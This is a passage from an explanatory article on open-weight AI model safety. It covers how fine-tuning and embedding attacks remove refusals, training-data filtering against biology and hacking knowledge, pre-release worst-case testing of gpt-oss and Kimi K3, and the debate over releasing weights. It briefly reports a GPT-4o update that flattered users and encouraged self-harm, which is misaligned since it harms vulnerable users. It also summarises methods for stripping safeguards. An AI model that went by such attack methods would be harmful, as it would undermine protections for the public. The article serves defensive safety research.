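A defence that only makes attacks harder can be worthwhile if its developers state its limits. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes, where one certificate means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a model would have to specify the types of attack, the number of attempts and the amount of computation.

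### What refusals still do

OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows both the value and the limits of refusals. As released, it scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a private copy to comply and to improve at biology. That copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

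Safety tuning still limits casual misuse, since someone who asks the released model a harmful question and gives up after a refusal gets no help from it. It also protects people who might otherwise come across harmful material by accident. Refusals are even more useful on a hosted service, where users can't edit the weights and the operator can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts. Safety tuning also gives companies that build products on an open-weight model a reasonable starting point without doing their own safety training.

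However, that company may accidentally remove the safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned models with circuit breakers on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology quickly returned. Developers who adapt a model to their own documents therefore need to retest its safeguards.

Some models are released with weak safeguards. British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Better refusal training would have made a difference, at least for users who don't modify the model.

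### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it under an embedding attack unless the attacker supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two terms related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to return the harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

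The filtered models were then fine-tuned for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. They resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the filtered knowledge back, as we would expect if the models had learned little of it in the first place.

The attack was small by other standards, taking about 17 hours on two processors and using text that amounted to less than 0.1% of the models' training data. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that this much computing would cost about $200. The post also notes that nobody has rigorously studied how the cost of breaking different safeguards changes with model size.

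O'Brien and colleagues also perturbed the models' internal vectors, fitting a universal attack to 32 questions and testing it on others. The attack was surprisingly effective when the model chose from a list of answers, but not when the researchers scored each answer separately. They suspect that it taught the models to guess better from the options. This is plausible because always choosing the longest option correctly answers 46% of the questions in the full benchmark.

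Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Filtered models did well on biology questions when the relevant abstract was included. Adding circuit breakers made it harder for the model to use the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters less if the text is easy to find and understand, since the attacker could read it without the model.

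Developers have had less success with filtering in larger models. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained without this reduction. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a model's exposure to a subject is much milder than removing nearly all of it.

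In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The table gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

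| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal reduced the model's improvement over Kimi K3 by about a sixth. Most of the improvement evidently came from material that Moonshot left in, probably including ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so the removal could not undo what K3 had already learned. These figures don't show whether an attacker could recover the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning.

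How well filtering training data works probably also depends on the subject being filtered. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science can produce durable safeguards, but that filtering works less well against simple tendencies such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive security work, which uses many of the same skills.

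### Judging a model before release

Developers need to know how well the released model resists harmful prompts and what an attacker could turn it into. These require different tests.

Faster tests can approximate the results of text attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six kinds of text attack on 33 small models. They used 727 attack prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a success if any of the 727 got a harmful reply. This took about 29 minutes of processor time per request, compared with about five seconds for an embedding attack and one second for making the request directly.

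The success rate of embedding attacks had a linear correlation of 0.87 with that of the full set of attacks, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation between models. Simple requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full set, so they put the models in nearly the right order. But they rarely worked except on the weakest models, so they poorly estimated the full set's success rate. Developers could use simple requests to choose between versions of a model, and embedding attacks to estimate how vulnerable a version is. Neither test has been shown to predict the effects of fine-tuning, because the full set contained only text attacks.

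Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could do by fine-tuning it. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computation, which is about 5,000 times the estimated cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to solve biology problems using web browsing and to complete hacking challenges.

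The biology model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and it led that one by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Training on hacking helped little, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing, so an attacker with a much smaller budget might get a large part of it.

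OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the decision to release the weights. The first was whether attackers could raise the model to the High level, and the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

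The study may have underestimated the risk, because its training sets were small and the researchers did not try putting back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not fine-tune the competing open models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

Comparing a new model only with existing open models can also miss gradual increases in dangerous abilities, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If ten releases in a row each raised the best score by three points, a dangerous ability could go from 50% to 80% without any single release looking like a large step. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test without the removal, but stayed just behind with it. Judged against DeepSeek's model, it added little, yet it solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

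OpenAI's approach was unusual in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested what their models could do after someone removed the safeguards.

Governments now do some of this testing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, scored Kimi K3 at 32% on a test of developing software exploits, making it the most capable open-weight model at that task. The previous leader, GLM-5.2, had scored 24%. On 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. The testers switched off the American closed models' system-level safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability, but the results therefore overstate what ordinary users can do with those models.

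### The case for release and the case for restraint

Open weights make independent research possible, and nearly all the experiments on embedding attacks, refusal directions and unlearning depended on them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Open weights also let researchers find mistakes in safety claims. Qi and colleagues could correct the claims made about TAR only because its inventors had published their model.

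Open weights also have benefits outside research. Companies and public bodies can run an open model on their own computers, keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs. They don't depend on a supplier that might raise its prices or withdraw the service. More developers can compete, and control over an important technology is less concentrated. If a comparable model is already public, withholding another one gives up these benefits and may do little to stop misuse.

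The argument for restraint starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. Developers also can't see how people use their open models or cut off someone who misuses them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

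Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare before abilities that first appear in closed models reach open ones.

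Developers may also have a legal reason for caution. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so they could be liable if criminals can easily adapt a model to cause it. American officials have so far criticised Moonshot mainly for how it built Kimi K3, accusing it of using banned Nvidia chips and training on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. These allegations have little to do with whether publishing the weights was safe.

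Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a model would add after someone has removed its refusals, so stronger refusals wouldn't settle it. The added harm can differ between a small model that knows little about weapons and a large one that can exploit most of the software flaws in a test.

Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it through their own service before they publish the weights. This gives outsiders time to test it while the developer can still change or withdraw it. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its apps on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which left at most twelve days for such tests.
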